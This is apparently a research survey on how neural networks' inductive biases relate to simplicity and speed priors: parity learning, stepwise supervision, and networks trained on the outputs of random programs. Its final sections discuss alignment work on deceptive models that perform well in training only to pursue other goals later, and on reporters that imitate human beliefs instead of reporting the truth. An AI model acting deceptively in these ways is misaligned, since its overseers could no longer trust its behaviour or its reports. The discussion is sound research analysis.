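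Learning a function may also take a larger network than computing it does. A network with about k units can compute the parity of k bits out of n, however large n is. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, prove that an idealised learner with noisy gradients can discover the parity only if the number of examples, multiplied by the number of effectively different features in the initial network, reaches about n^(k−1). For 4 bits out of 100, this product is a million, so a network with 10 features needs at least about 100,000 examples, and one with 1,000 features needs at least about 1,000. Ordinary training may not achieve this trade-off, because Barak and colleagues found that beyond a certain width, wider networks learned no faster. But if the theorem describes real networks even roughly, part of a large network is needed only to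 find the function, and a prior over finished functions does not account for that.

### Functions that can be learned in stages

Adding simpler terms to the label can make a hard parity easy. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three unknown bits:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3\qquad\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$$

The network has to find all three bits of h₁ together, but with h₂ the label correlates directly with z₁, so the network learns that bit first. Once some units respond to z₁, they help the network learn z₂ from the second term, and then z₃ from the third. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn such a function from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input bits, only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. Apart from some exceptional functions,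 this condition is also sufficient.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, the same three researchers (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended the idea to larger jumps. They define a function's *leap* as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that gradient descent needs about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with a modified training procedure and inputs drawn from a bell curve.

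One of their experiments used 100 input bits and a sum of four terms, involving the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned the terms one after another, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. By the same formula, learning the parity of those 14 bits alone would take about d¹³, or 10²⁶, steps.

Program length and running time can both fail to predict what networks learn easily. A program that computes the parity of four unknown bits out of 100 has to specify their positions, which takes about 22 bits. The staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ also requires their order, which adds about 5 bits, and it takes slightly longer to compute. M and S_Kt therefore give the parity more weight, but gradient descent needs on the order of 100 steps to learn the staircase and a million to learn the parity.

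*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) shows that this kind of learning can also build deep computations. The paper studies functions whose complicated terms are products of a few simpler ones. With 16 input bits, for example, the label might be a weighted sum of products of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits. Each layer of the network can multiply pairs of products from the layer below. The products that appear in the sum correlate with the label, so training can identify which ones to keep. The number of layers grows logarithmically with the number of bits, and the training time grows only polynomially.

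Ren and colleagues also prove that networks with a constant number of layers, smooth units and limited weights cannot even approximate these functions as the number of bits grows. So training can find a computation that needs many successive steps if the label partly reflects each step. But their procedure trains one layer at a time and adjusts weights individually, so the theorem does not show that ordinary gradient descent would succeed.

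### Supervising the intermediate steps

A trainer can also show the network the intermediate results without changing the function. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of k bits into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight relevant bits, the tree has four parities at the bottom level, two at the next, and one at the top, which is the answer. The transformer writes these seven values one at a time, and training compares each with the correct value.

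For 64-bit inputs, the network has to find one pair among at most a few thousand at each step of the computation. To find all 32 relevant bits at once, it would have to choose among about 1.8 × 10^18 sets. Kim and Suzuki prove that with somewhat more than d² examples, a single step of gradient descent is enough to learn the whole parity by this stepwise method. A learner that sees only the final answers needs a number of gradient steps that grows with d, even with far more examples.

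An experiment compared four training methods on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits, using 100,000 examples. The first network ran its layer 31 times but received feedback only on the final answer, and it learned nothing. The second received feedback on every intermediate value but had to build on its own earlier values, which were still wrong, and its final answers never improved. The third built on the correct earlier values during training and solved the task. The fourth built on its own values and also solved the task, with the help of a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked.

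The first network had as much running time as the third, so it did not fail for lack of time. The intermediate labels helped by providing a training signal for each small part of the computation. They also removed much of the search, since whoever wrote them already knew which bits were relevant.

Similar guarantees exist for other sequential tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to track a changing state by writing it out, including on tasks that a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot solve in a single pass. How far the learned method generalizes to longer inputs depends on the task's algebraic structure.

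### Shortcuts that fail on longer inputs

Liu and colleagues tested whether transformers learn parallel methods. They trained networks with up to 16 layers on 19 finite-state machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. A 16-layer network cannot update a state 100 times in succession, so these networks must have found a shortcut. Training was unstable, and the more complicated machines needed more layers.

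Training showed the networks the correct state after every symbol, which helped them considerably. For parity, the first few states depend on only a few bits, so they are easy to learn. When Liu and colleagues hid a large enough share of the states in a task about shuffling five objects, transformers could fail to find a good solution. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, still worked.

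The shortcuts also failed more often on unusual inputs. To compute parity, the transformers seemed to count the ones and then recall whether that count was odd or even. A random string of 100 bits usually has 50 ones, give or take 5, so a count of 80 hardly ever appeared in training. The transformers' accuracy fell on rare counts and dropped sharply on longer strings. LSTMs and transformers that had learned to write out the state step by step stayed perfectly accurate.

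None of this proves that gradient descent favours shortcuts, because the shallow networks could not run the step-by-step method in one pass. A better test is to give the network both options, as *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) did by combining attention with recurrent layers. The attention layers still learned shortcuts that failed on longer sequences, and delaying their training improved generalization to those sequences. One explanation is that the attention layers learn a partly correct shortcut before the recurrent layers learn the general rule.

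*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers tended to learn separate solutions for different sequence lengths, while recurrent networks used the same solution for all lengths. A single rule for every length is a shorter program than a collection of separate rules, so the transformer result is also evidence against a bias towards short programs.

Looped transformers have enough time for the step-by-step method. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested them on shuffles of five objects. The table gives the share of sequences each network got exactly right. Length 40 was within the training range.

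| Network | Length 40 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers with 2 or 6 layers | at most 14.4% | – |
| Looped transformer, one pass per 8 symbols | at most 14.4% | – |
| Looped transformer, one pass per symbol | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 85.8% |

More passes helped at length 40, but the looped transformer did not learn a rule that worked at length 1,000. The LSTM, which has to process the symbols in order, did much better. Liu and colleagues' transformers did far better than the ones here at similar lengths, but they had up to 16 layers and were the best of 20 runs.

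Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct choice between a shallower and a deeper method in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained transformers with two attention layers to sort 16 different whole numbers, a task that a transformer with one attention layer can also learn. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some still sorted perfectly and others failed completely. They could steer a network towards either method by changing the size of the initial weights in different layers.

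The networks that used both layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the others did not. One reason is that long lists contain many numbers that are close together. A network that relied on one attention layer could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, and such runs are very rare in random lists of 16. The two-layer networks handled small gaps between numbers mainly in the first layer and large gaps in the second.

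The result was reversed on a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, where the networks that used one attention layer did better on long lists. These experiments show neither a general preference for the shallower method nor a general advantage to it. This is what one would expect if depth limits what a network can compute but using fewer layers saves no computation, since a network runs its second layer whether or not it needs it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open the question of when gradient training favours algebraic shortcuts over step-by-step or pairwise methods.

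### Charging a model for the length of its answer

Models that write out their reasoning can vary how much time they use. Many learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, it does not penalise extra time.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained a model to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences showed the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the final result. After more than 10 million sequences, the model's most likely response was still a one-token guess, which was right half the time. A few rounds of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%, and its typical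 answer grew from 1 token to 50.

The model had already learned to write correct long answers, but it gave them only about a quarter of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, all the long ones and half the short ones remain, so the long answers' share rises to 40%. The next two rounds raise it to 57% and then 73%. The model could in principle have learned a faster method, because a shallow transformer can compute parity in a single pass. But gradient descent gets almost no signal for learning that method, so the model learned the slower one.

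A developer could penalise this time by subtracting a small amount c from the reward for each token. A one-token guess would then receive 0.5 − c on average, and a correct 50-token answer 1 − 50c. The long answer receives more only if c is below about 0.01. For the parity of 1,000 bits, c would have to be below 0.0005. A penalty of 0.005 per token would therefore favour computing the parity of 50 bits but guessing the parity of 1,000.

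A penalty on the logarithm of the length, as in Levin complexity, avoids much of this. If each doubling of the length lowers the score by 0.04, the worked answer scores about 0.77 on the 50-bit problem and 0.60 on the 1,000-bit one, both better than a guess. Either kind of penalty, if set too high, would probably make the model guess again on these problems, since it has no other fast method that it can easily learn. On tasks where a shorter method is easy to learn, the same penalty might remove unnecessary steps without making the answers worse.

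### What a speed prior predicts about these networks

S_Kt makes at least one correct prediction, which is that time alone should do little to discourage a model from writing out its reasoning. Writing 50 tokens after reading 50 bits roughly doubles the number of tokens the model processes, which adds a penalty of about one bit, while a model that guesses loses a bit on every example.

The complexity measure behind S_Kt also gives a rough estimate of how long an isolated parity takes to learn. Levin search would have to try about 3.9 million sets to find four relevant bits among 100, and the formula for gradient descent gives about a million steps. As a prior, however, S_Kt badly understates the difficulty. Going from 4 to 8 relevant bits out of 50 adds only about 11 bits to the program, so a learner that predicts with S_Kt would need about 11 more examples, while gradient descent would need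 about 6 million times as many examples for 8 bits as for 4.

The search estimate fails for staircases. Levin search tests whole programs and cannot build on a partly correct one, so it would take somewhat longer to find the staircase than the parity.

S_Kt also fails to predict the shortcuts. On a machine that does one thing at a time, counting the ones in a string takes about as long as flipping a stored bit at each one. The shortcut therefore saves no time, and its stored list of odd and even counts makes its program longer. S_Kt would favour the rule that works at every length, which the shallow transformers did not learn. To predict what these networks learn, a prior would have to penalise the number of successive rounds and the largest jump gradient descent must make without intermediate reductions in loss.

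## Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

A prior over programs can also enter a network through its training data. A researcher draws programs at random, runs each one for a limited number of steps, and trains a network to predict the outputs symbol by symbol, without access to the programs. The network's weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the earlier symbols in that sequence, which is called in-context learning. Researchers call this approach amortisation because one compute-intensive training run replaces a separate search for programs for each prediction.

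### Why the mixture minimises the loss

Let ξ(x) be the probability that this procedure produces the sequence x. It is the mixture over programs with hard limits on length and steps, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. If a network gives x the probability ρ(x), its expected total log loss on sequences of a fixed length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{\rho(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right]$$

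The first term on the right is the same for every network. The second is the network's expected regret against the mixture. It is never negative, because the average of ρ/ξ is at most one and the average of log₂(ρ/ξ) is at most the logarithm of that average. It is zero only if ρ and ξ agree on every sequence that the procedure can produce.

For example, suppose 4,000 training sequences begin with ten zeros, and 3,900 of them continue with another zero. The network minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 97.5% to another zero. Short programs are sampled more often than long ones, so this frequency already reflects their greater weight in the mixture.

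The calculation identifies the best possible predictor, but doesn't guarantee that a network can represent it or that training will find it. A trained network is a fast predictor, so if the step limit is high enough for programs to run a secure pseudorandom generator, the network cannot predict the generator's output for most seeds. Such programs are so rare in the mixture that failing on them hardly raises the average loss.

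### Training on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to train networks on data from a universal machine. The programs that generated the data are strings built from seven instructions, which move a pointer along a memory tape, change the value under it, print that value, or open or close a loop with a bracket. The machine skips unmatched brackets, so every string is a valid program. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols.

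A program that fills all 256 places averages fewer than four steps per symbol, so the mixture contains only very fast programs. Within the limit, running time does not affect a program's weight. If the step limit were random, as in Schmidhuber's GUESS procedure, the optimum of the same training would be a rescaled version of S_Fast.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Choosing the instructions with unequal probabilities yields 137 times as many interesting programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this change keeps the mixture universal when there are no limits on length and steps. The main condition is that every program keeps a positive probability. The resulting mixture is the same as M built on a different reference machine.

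The experiments compared five architectures: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory stack, recurrent networks with a memory tape, and transformers. Each was trained in three sizes, with three random initialisations, on 64 million sequences.

A separate experiment used data generated by random context trees. The exact optimum is known for this data because context tree weighting computes the ideal mixture over the trees. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM had about the same regret as context tree weighting. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, at least when they are simple.

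Nobody had computed the exact mixture for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues removed redundant instructions from each program and used −log₂ of the shortened program's prior probability as a baseline. The exact mixture must do at least this well, because it includes that program. All the networks beat the baseline, and larger ones had lower regret. However, the baseline is loose because many other programs may print the same output, so beating it does not show how close the networks came to the mixture.

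The networks trained on random programs also did better than random guessing on other data. Transformers transferred best to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the context trees. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers failed to generalise on either the context trees or the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs did best on the trees. Every architecture had the same training data, so the differences must come from the networks and how they learn.

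### Random networks in place of random programs

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) generates data by passing noise through LSTMs with random weights. The procedure keeps a store of sequences, at first half random characters and half a single repeated character. In each round, a new random LSTM reads some of the stored sequences and writes replacements for them. A transformer trains on sequences drawn from the store, which over time have passed through more and more random networks.

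The theory behind this treats each pass as one step of a computation. Suppose a random LSTM has probability p of carrying out exactly one step of a universal machine. Then n steps in a row have probability pⁿ, and the regret of the resulting mixture against the machine's n-step output distribution is at most

$$n\log_2\frac1p+c$$

bits, where c covers setting up the machine and reading its output. Even if p were one in a million, which is surely far too high, a computation of 1,000 steps would add about 20,000 bits.

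Each step adds a fixed number of bits in this bound, as in the prior that favoured literal listings over nearly all patterns. The true weights could be much higher than the bound, since one random network may replace many steps, but no theorem shows that they are. Bloem points out that the guarantee disappears as the number of steps grows without limit.

The experiments give more reason for optimism. Bloem tested the transformer on six simple data sets, including natural language and code, without training it on any of them. It beat uniform guessing over 256 characters on all six, and larger models did better. The main baseline was a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five preceding ones, using counts from the sequence so far. The transformer beat this baseline on some data sets but not on others, including synthetic ones for which a better predictor is known to exist.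 When Bloem then trained the transformer on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than a model that started from random weights.

### A generator that adapts to the learner

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed distribution over programs with one that changes during training. Two transformers start from random weights. The generator writes programs for a machine similar to the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and the learner trains on the programs' outputs. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write programs that earn a high reward, but penalises it for moving too far from a prior that favours short programs.

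A program earns a high reward when the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's new output is large and lies along the direction in which the learner's weights have moved during the second half of training so far. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would fail, because a program can make its output harder to predict by inserting random bytes. Random bytes should give a gradient unrelated to past learning, and output that the learner has already mastered gives almost no gradient, so neither should earn a high reward.

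The main control drew programs from a fixed prior over the same instructions. Cowsik and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on text, images, speech, music and other data that neither had been trained on. The loss fell roughly as a power of the training computation with self-play, and much more slowly with the fixed prior.

The self-play learner also learned new tasks from examples in its context. With enough examples, it was almost 100% accurate at reversing strings and at recalling which items had appeared together. On an addition task, it began to produce the four lower binary digits correctly after about four examples, and the four higher ones after about eight. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability.

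One reason for the difference is that random programs rarely print anything useful. Cowsik and colleagues looked for five kinds of mathematical sequence among 164 million programs from the fixed prior and found only arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The self-play generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers within 512 rounds, while the researchers estimate that the fixed prior would have needed more than 53,000.

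Both distributions give some probability to every program within the length limit, so without the resource limits both mixtures would be universal by the theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues. The large gap between them therefore comes from the weights they give particular programs. Universality guarantees only that the regret against any given program is bounded by a constant, and that constant can still determine the outcome even with billions of bytes of training data.

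The reward also moves the training data away from M. It favours programs whose outputs the learner can learn by gradient descent, so the generator's distribution partly reflects the learner's inductive bias. For example, a short program that runs a secure pseudorandom generator should receive almost no reward.

A second control used random grammars, which produce nested structures like those in language. The grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, and Cowsik and colleagues chose some training settings based on results on text and DNA, so natural data had a small indirect influence. Self-play also cannot teach facts about the world, which limits how low the loss on natural text can go.

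### Claims about ordinary language models

Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesise in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that language models trained on human text already approximate universal induction. They cite proofs that transformers can imitate any Turing machine, and evidence that large random networks contain smaller ones that training can strengthen, much as M shifts weight towards programs that fit the data. They also cite counterevidence that transformers fail on longer sequences, although they suspect that the way Grau-Moya and colleagues encoded positions may have caused these failures. They propose weaker versions of the hypothesis too, including one in which a transformer is a mixture of finite-state machines or other simple devices.

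Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove the connection. For a text x, they construct a program from these parts:

- the trained model, including its weights;
- a compressed version of x, whose length is roughly the model's log loss on x;
- the number of steps needed to decompress it;
- a random seed s, with which the model continues the text after x.

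They then build the model into the universal machine, so the program no longer has to contain it. Adding up the weights of the remaining programs over all seeds gives

$$\overline M(x)=\sum_{s}2^{-\ell(x,s)}\;\le\;M(x)$$

where ℓ(x,s) is the length of the program. The inequality holds because M includes these programs along with all others. A lower loss on x makes the compressed text shorter and raises the left side, from which Wan and Mei conclude that training brings it closer to M. For predictions, they state that

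$$\frac{M(xw)}{M(x)}\approx\frac{\overline M(xw)}{\overline M(x)}\approx\frac14\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^2P(w\mid x)$$

where w is a possible next word, t is the number of words in x, and P(w | x) is the model's own prediction. The factor in front of P is the same for every w, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The inequality is correct, but it applies to every computable predictor. A predictor that gives each bit probability one half never learns anything, yet it also yields a set of programs with a total weight below M(x). Lowering the loss on some texts doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to M on every text. The model's probabilities for all texts of a given length sum to one, so raising some means lowering others.

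Wan and Mei give no bound on the error in the first "≈", and Putnam's argument shows that no such bound can hold for all computable data. On the sequence that defeats the model, the model's predictions eventually differ from M's by nearly one half or more at every step.

Building the model into the machine also changes which version of M the theorem concerns. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits to store. By the invariance theorem, the version of M on the new machine may differ from one on an ordinary machine by about that many bits of regret. The inequality is therefore much weaker for a machine that does not already contain the model.

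Wan and Mei also tested ways to choose examples for a prompt. They gave four language models ten worked examples of a text classification task, taking either those on which the model had been least confident of the right label or those on which it had been most confident. The low-confidence examples gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to about 13 percentage points. This result is useful for writing prompts, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because examples that a model gets wrong carry more information for almost any learner, whether or not it resembles M.

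On human text, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the distribution the text came from, by the calculation at the start of this section. If the text contains many kinds of task, a good model may infer the current task from its context and weigh the possibilities like a Bayesian mixture. The weights would be how often people write each kind of text, and nothing in the training objective makes them match program lengths.

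Showing that a model is close to a particular mixture requires a bound on its expected regret against that mixture on the relevant data. Suwandi (2026) notes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that neither of these papers provides such a bound for any model in use. Neither a low training loss nor good prediction of unrelated text provides one.

### What the training data leave open

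Even when the training data come from a universal machine, more than one predictor minimises the loss on a finite sample. One is a table that records how often each symbol followed each prefix in the training set. The table contains no prediction for a prefix that never occurred, so a network that reproduces it could predict anything there. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection to the work of Grau-Moya and colleagues and of Cowsik and colleagues, and conclude that the synthetic data alone cannot explain why these networks predict well on unseen inputs.

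The language of Grau-Moya and colleagues has about 280 million programs of just ten instructions, so most of them cannot have run during training on 64 million sequences. Some test sequences will still have appeared in training, because short programs come up often and many programs print the same output. For the rest, the network had to generalize from other sequences.

Li and Teng prove that the part of the average squared error caused by a finite sample falls exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate depends on the mixture and the sequence length, and could be extremely slow. For log loss, the expected regret may be infinite at every sample size, because a learner can give probability zero to something it has not yet seen.

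Ideally, the network would also learn from the data the right way to generalize beyond it, by treating the distribution over programs as unknown and averaging over all possible distributions. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes this ideal, which is as incomputable as M. It also needs a prior over distributions, so we would still have to explain where that prior's bias comes from.

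Experiments could still measure how much each source contributes. In the most direct one, researchers would train identical networks on data from two machines that favour opposite predictions, such as Neth's "natural" and "gruesome" machines, which differ on what follows a run of zeros. Before training, they would remove every sequence with a chosen prefix from both datasets, then test how each network continues that prefix. If the networks make the same predictions, their own bias determines the result. If each network's predictions match the mixture for its own machine, the training data has changed how the network generalises.

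With small enough programs, researchers could compute the exact answers. There are about 6.7 million programs of up to eight instructions. Running each for 1,000 steps means about 6.7 billion steps in total, which would take a few seconds on a machine that runs a billion steps a second. These answers would replace the loose baseline that Grau-Moya and colleagues had to use.

Another experiment would keep the data fixed and weaken the network's bias, for example by using the large initial weights that made the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues favour complex functions. If the network still predicted the outputs of unseen programs well, more of its success could be attributed to the data.

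Cowsik and colleagues have already run part of a third test. They trained new, small transformers on the outputs of programs from different stages of self-play. The transformers trained on outputs from later stages predicted text, audio and images better, so the data had become more useful to learners that played no part in producing it. But these learners had the same architecture as the one whose gradients had shaped the data. Training LSTMs on the same outputs would show whether the patterns in the data help many kinds of learner or mainly transformers.

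## Using a time penalty to steer which algorithm a network learns

Two algorithms can agree on all the training data but differ elsewhere. One might do the intended task, while the other works out which answers will score well and gives those. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, want training to find the first. The second seems to need extra reasoning, so a penalty on running time might favour the intended algorithm. Hubinger (2022) weighs the case for and against this idea in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. In that work, "speed prior" refers to a family of penalties, including those on the number of gates in a circuit, on its depth, and on a Turing machine's running time combined with its program length.

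### Reporting what a model knows

One case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in which a model predicts what a set of sensors will show. If someone tampers with the sensors, everything may look fine while something bad happens out of view, but the model's internal calculations may contain information about what happened. Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from those calculations, but people can only check answers about things they can observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues note that designing a system to be honest may be especially hard for questions about variables hidden from the human.

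Two kinds of reporter would fit the answers people can check. A direct translator translates what the model has computed into human terms. A human imitator predicts what a person looking at the sensors would believe and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right, and different answers when tampering fools the person.

ARC hoped that a penalty on computation might favour the translator. The imitator has to simulate a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already calculated. One objection is that a very capable predictor has a much larger model of the world than a person does, so searching it could take longer than simulating the person. ARC replied that neither reporter can reason perfectly with limited computation. Both give better answers the more they compute,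 and the translator can use the predictor's work without repeating it.

Hubinger considers this fragile because it requires training questions so hard that the imitator cannot always get them right. ARC's *ELK prize results* also discusses cases in which the human imitator is both simpler and faster than the translator. In those cases, no combined penalty on length and time can favor the translator.

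Even a faster translator may have a longer program. The imitator's length depends only on how people think, but the translator has to handle whatever concepts the predictor uses, and there is no obvious limit to how complicated those could be. To see what this does to the trade-off, suppose three reporters answer all the training questions correctly:

| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per answer |
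|---|---|---|
| Human imitator | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Direct translator | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Lookup table of the training answers | 100 million | 1,000 |

With the logarithmic time penalty of S_Kt, the translator's thousandfold speed advantage saves only 10 bits, while its extra length adds 100,000, so the imitator has a much lower total. With a fixed penalty per step instead, the translator has the lowest total if that penalty is between about 0.0001 and 100 bits. Below that range the imitator has the lowest total, and above it the lookup table does. The range is wide, but it depends on lengths and running times that nobody would know beforehand. If the translator were longer than 100 million bits, the table would be both shorter and faster, and no time penalty would select the translator.

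### Lookup tables and other shortcuts

Hubinger argues that any sufficiently strong time penalty leads to a lookup table that memorises everything. On a Turing machine, the table can be part of the machine's instructions, so the machine can output the answer as soon as it has read the question.

A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* disputes that penalizing circuit depth always favors a lookup table over the intended function. A circuit needs a depth of about log n to look up one of n entries, or about 20 for a million entries. If the intended function just returns the last bit of its input, it needs only constant depth and is faster than the table. The reply in the thread is that realistic tasks need more depth than log n, so the table is still faster for them.

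The commenter also proposes penalizing the time signals take to travel. Only about t³ components fit within reach of a signal that travels for time t, so looking up one of a billion entries would take on the order of 1,000 time units instead of 30. Penalizing circuit size also discourages large tables. Hubinger likes circuit size because it doesn't require choosing how to weigh length against time, but has no particular reason to think its built-in weighting is the right one for selecting the translator.

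A weaker time penalty can favour shortcuts that stop short of full memorisation. In Hubinger's example, a program simulates spheres bouncing in a box, and in the training data the spheres collide only with close neighbours. A fast program would check only nearby pairs for collisions, and it would fail once the spheres started to mix. With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs, of which perhaps 5,000 are close. Skipping the rest cuts the number of checks by a factor of about 100, which reduces the penalty under S_Kt by about 7 bits. The code for skipping them probably takes more than 7 bits, so S_Kt would favour the general rule, while a high enough penalty per step would favour the shortcut. More varied training data would also favour the general rule.

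### The argument about deceptive models

In this literature, a deceptive model is one that pursues a goal other than the intended one and does well in training only because that gets it selected. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) explains why a preference for short programs might lead to such a model. For a hard enough task, the shortest solution could be a general-purpose optimiser with a very simple goal. Most simple goals differ from the intended one, but an optimiser with such a goal could still do well in training if it worked out that this would let it pursue the goal later.

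The hope is that a charge for time would work against such a model:

1. Every successful model has to work out how to do the task.
2. A deceptive model also has to work out that doing the task serves its own goal, and to check whether training is over.
3. This additional work does not improve its performance in training.
4. A model that skips the work can therefore perform equally well in less time.

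Even if all four steps hold, the faster model may need a longer program. Under S_Kt, a deceptive model that takes twice as long as the faster one is penalized by only one bit, so it still has more weight if its program is two bits shorter.

The extra time could also be much less than double. Hubinger points out that a model with memory can store its conclusion about what training rewards instead of deriving it each time. If the task takes a trillion steps and retrieving the conclusion takes a million, S_Kt penalises the deception by about a millionth of a bit. A penalty per step would be larger, but it also favours lookup tables. I think the main weakness of the argument is that the time penalties that give good predictions barely penalise deception, and those that would penalise it substantially tend to damage generalisation.

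The effect of a time penalty also depends on how running time is combined across inputs. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) compares penalties on worst-case and average running time. Suppose an honest program needs 10, 20, 30 and 100 steps on four tasks, and a deceptive one needs 15 more on each of the first three. Both take 100 steps in the worst case, so a worst-case penalty doesn't distinguish them. The deceptive program averages about 51 steps and the honest one 40, so an average-case penalty favours the honest program. In a circuit without loops, worst-case and average time are the same, because every gate operates on every input.

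### A fast search need not find a fast algorithm

A time penalty might also select a program that runs its own search for an algorithm. If each task is "learn from these examples, then classify this image", the fastest solution may be to train a small model and run it. The penalty covers the whole process, including the search, so it favours whichever algorithm is quickest to find, which is not necessarily the quickest to run.

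Levin search finds a 20-bit program that takes a million steps before it finds a 30-bit program that takes 10,000 steps, even though the shorter program runs 100 times more slowly. Finding the first takes about 10^12 steps, and finding the second takes about 10^13. If short programs tend to be deceptive, a time penalty on the outer program does not prevent the inner search from finding a deceptive one.

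*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* turns this into a conditional proof. The proof assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by searching for a policy and running it, and that on one of these tasks it finds a deceptive policy. Combining the tasks into one varied task leaves the smallest circuit unchanged, so that circuit is deceptive on the combined task. A commenter notes that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any other property. The conclusion therefore depends on whether such tasks exist.

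Another commenter doubts that the smallest circuit would run a search. People use machine learning when they don't know the answer, the commenter argues, but the smallest circuit could already contain the answer that the search would have found. Hubinger responds that stored answers take up more room with every additional problem while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough problems the learning algorithm should be smaller. The commenter accepts that a pure lookup table would eventually lose, but still expects a collection of good direct rules to beat a search.

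### Counting programs and counting networks

All of this concerns what a prior would favour. Belrose and Pope (2024) started a dispute that was partly about whether real training behaves like such a prior. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises the argument that, because many more goals lead to deception than to honest good performance, training will probably produce a deceptive model.

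Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, although almost all functions that fit those examples are wrong nearly everywhere else. They conclude that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training finds, and put the chance that deceptive models arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

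In a reply on the same page, Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake and counts programs instead. Under M, a 100-bit rule has a weight of 2^(−100). Programs that memorise the training data and share 200 bits of essential code have a total weight of at most 2^(−200), even if their remaining bits can specify any behaviour on new inputs, so counting programs predicts generalisation.

For deception, Hubinger supposes that the honest and deceptive models differ only in the description of their goal. If the intended goal takes 50 bits, and "some long-term goal" takes 30 bits plus another 40 to specify which one, then each deceptive program is 20 bits longer than the honest one. But there are 2^40 deceptive programs, so together they have about a million times the honest program's weight. As Hubinger acknowledges, this result depends on the assumption that "some long-term goal" takes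 fewer bits to describe than the intended goal. The calculation ignores running time. If deception doubled the running time, S_Kt would only reduce the ratio from a million to half a million.

Belrose answers that this analysis has "zero relevance to deep learning". Training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, so it does not choose among programs of different lengths or speeds. Belrose and Pope also point out that real networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that training was over. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement.

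Hubinger replies that one can restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size. He would in principle prefer to count settings of a network's weights, but thinks researchers don't understand that space well enough. The seven-bit experiments did count weight settings, though only for functions too small to represent a goal. Neither side has a calculation for a large network. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes explicit that such an argument applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The two sides disagree about what counts as a strong reason.

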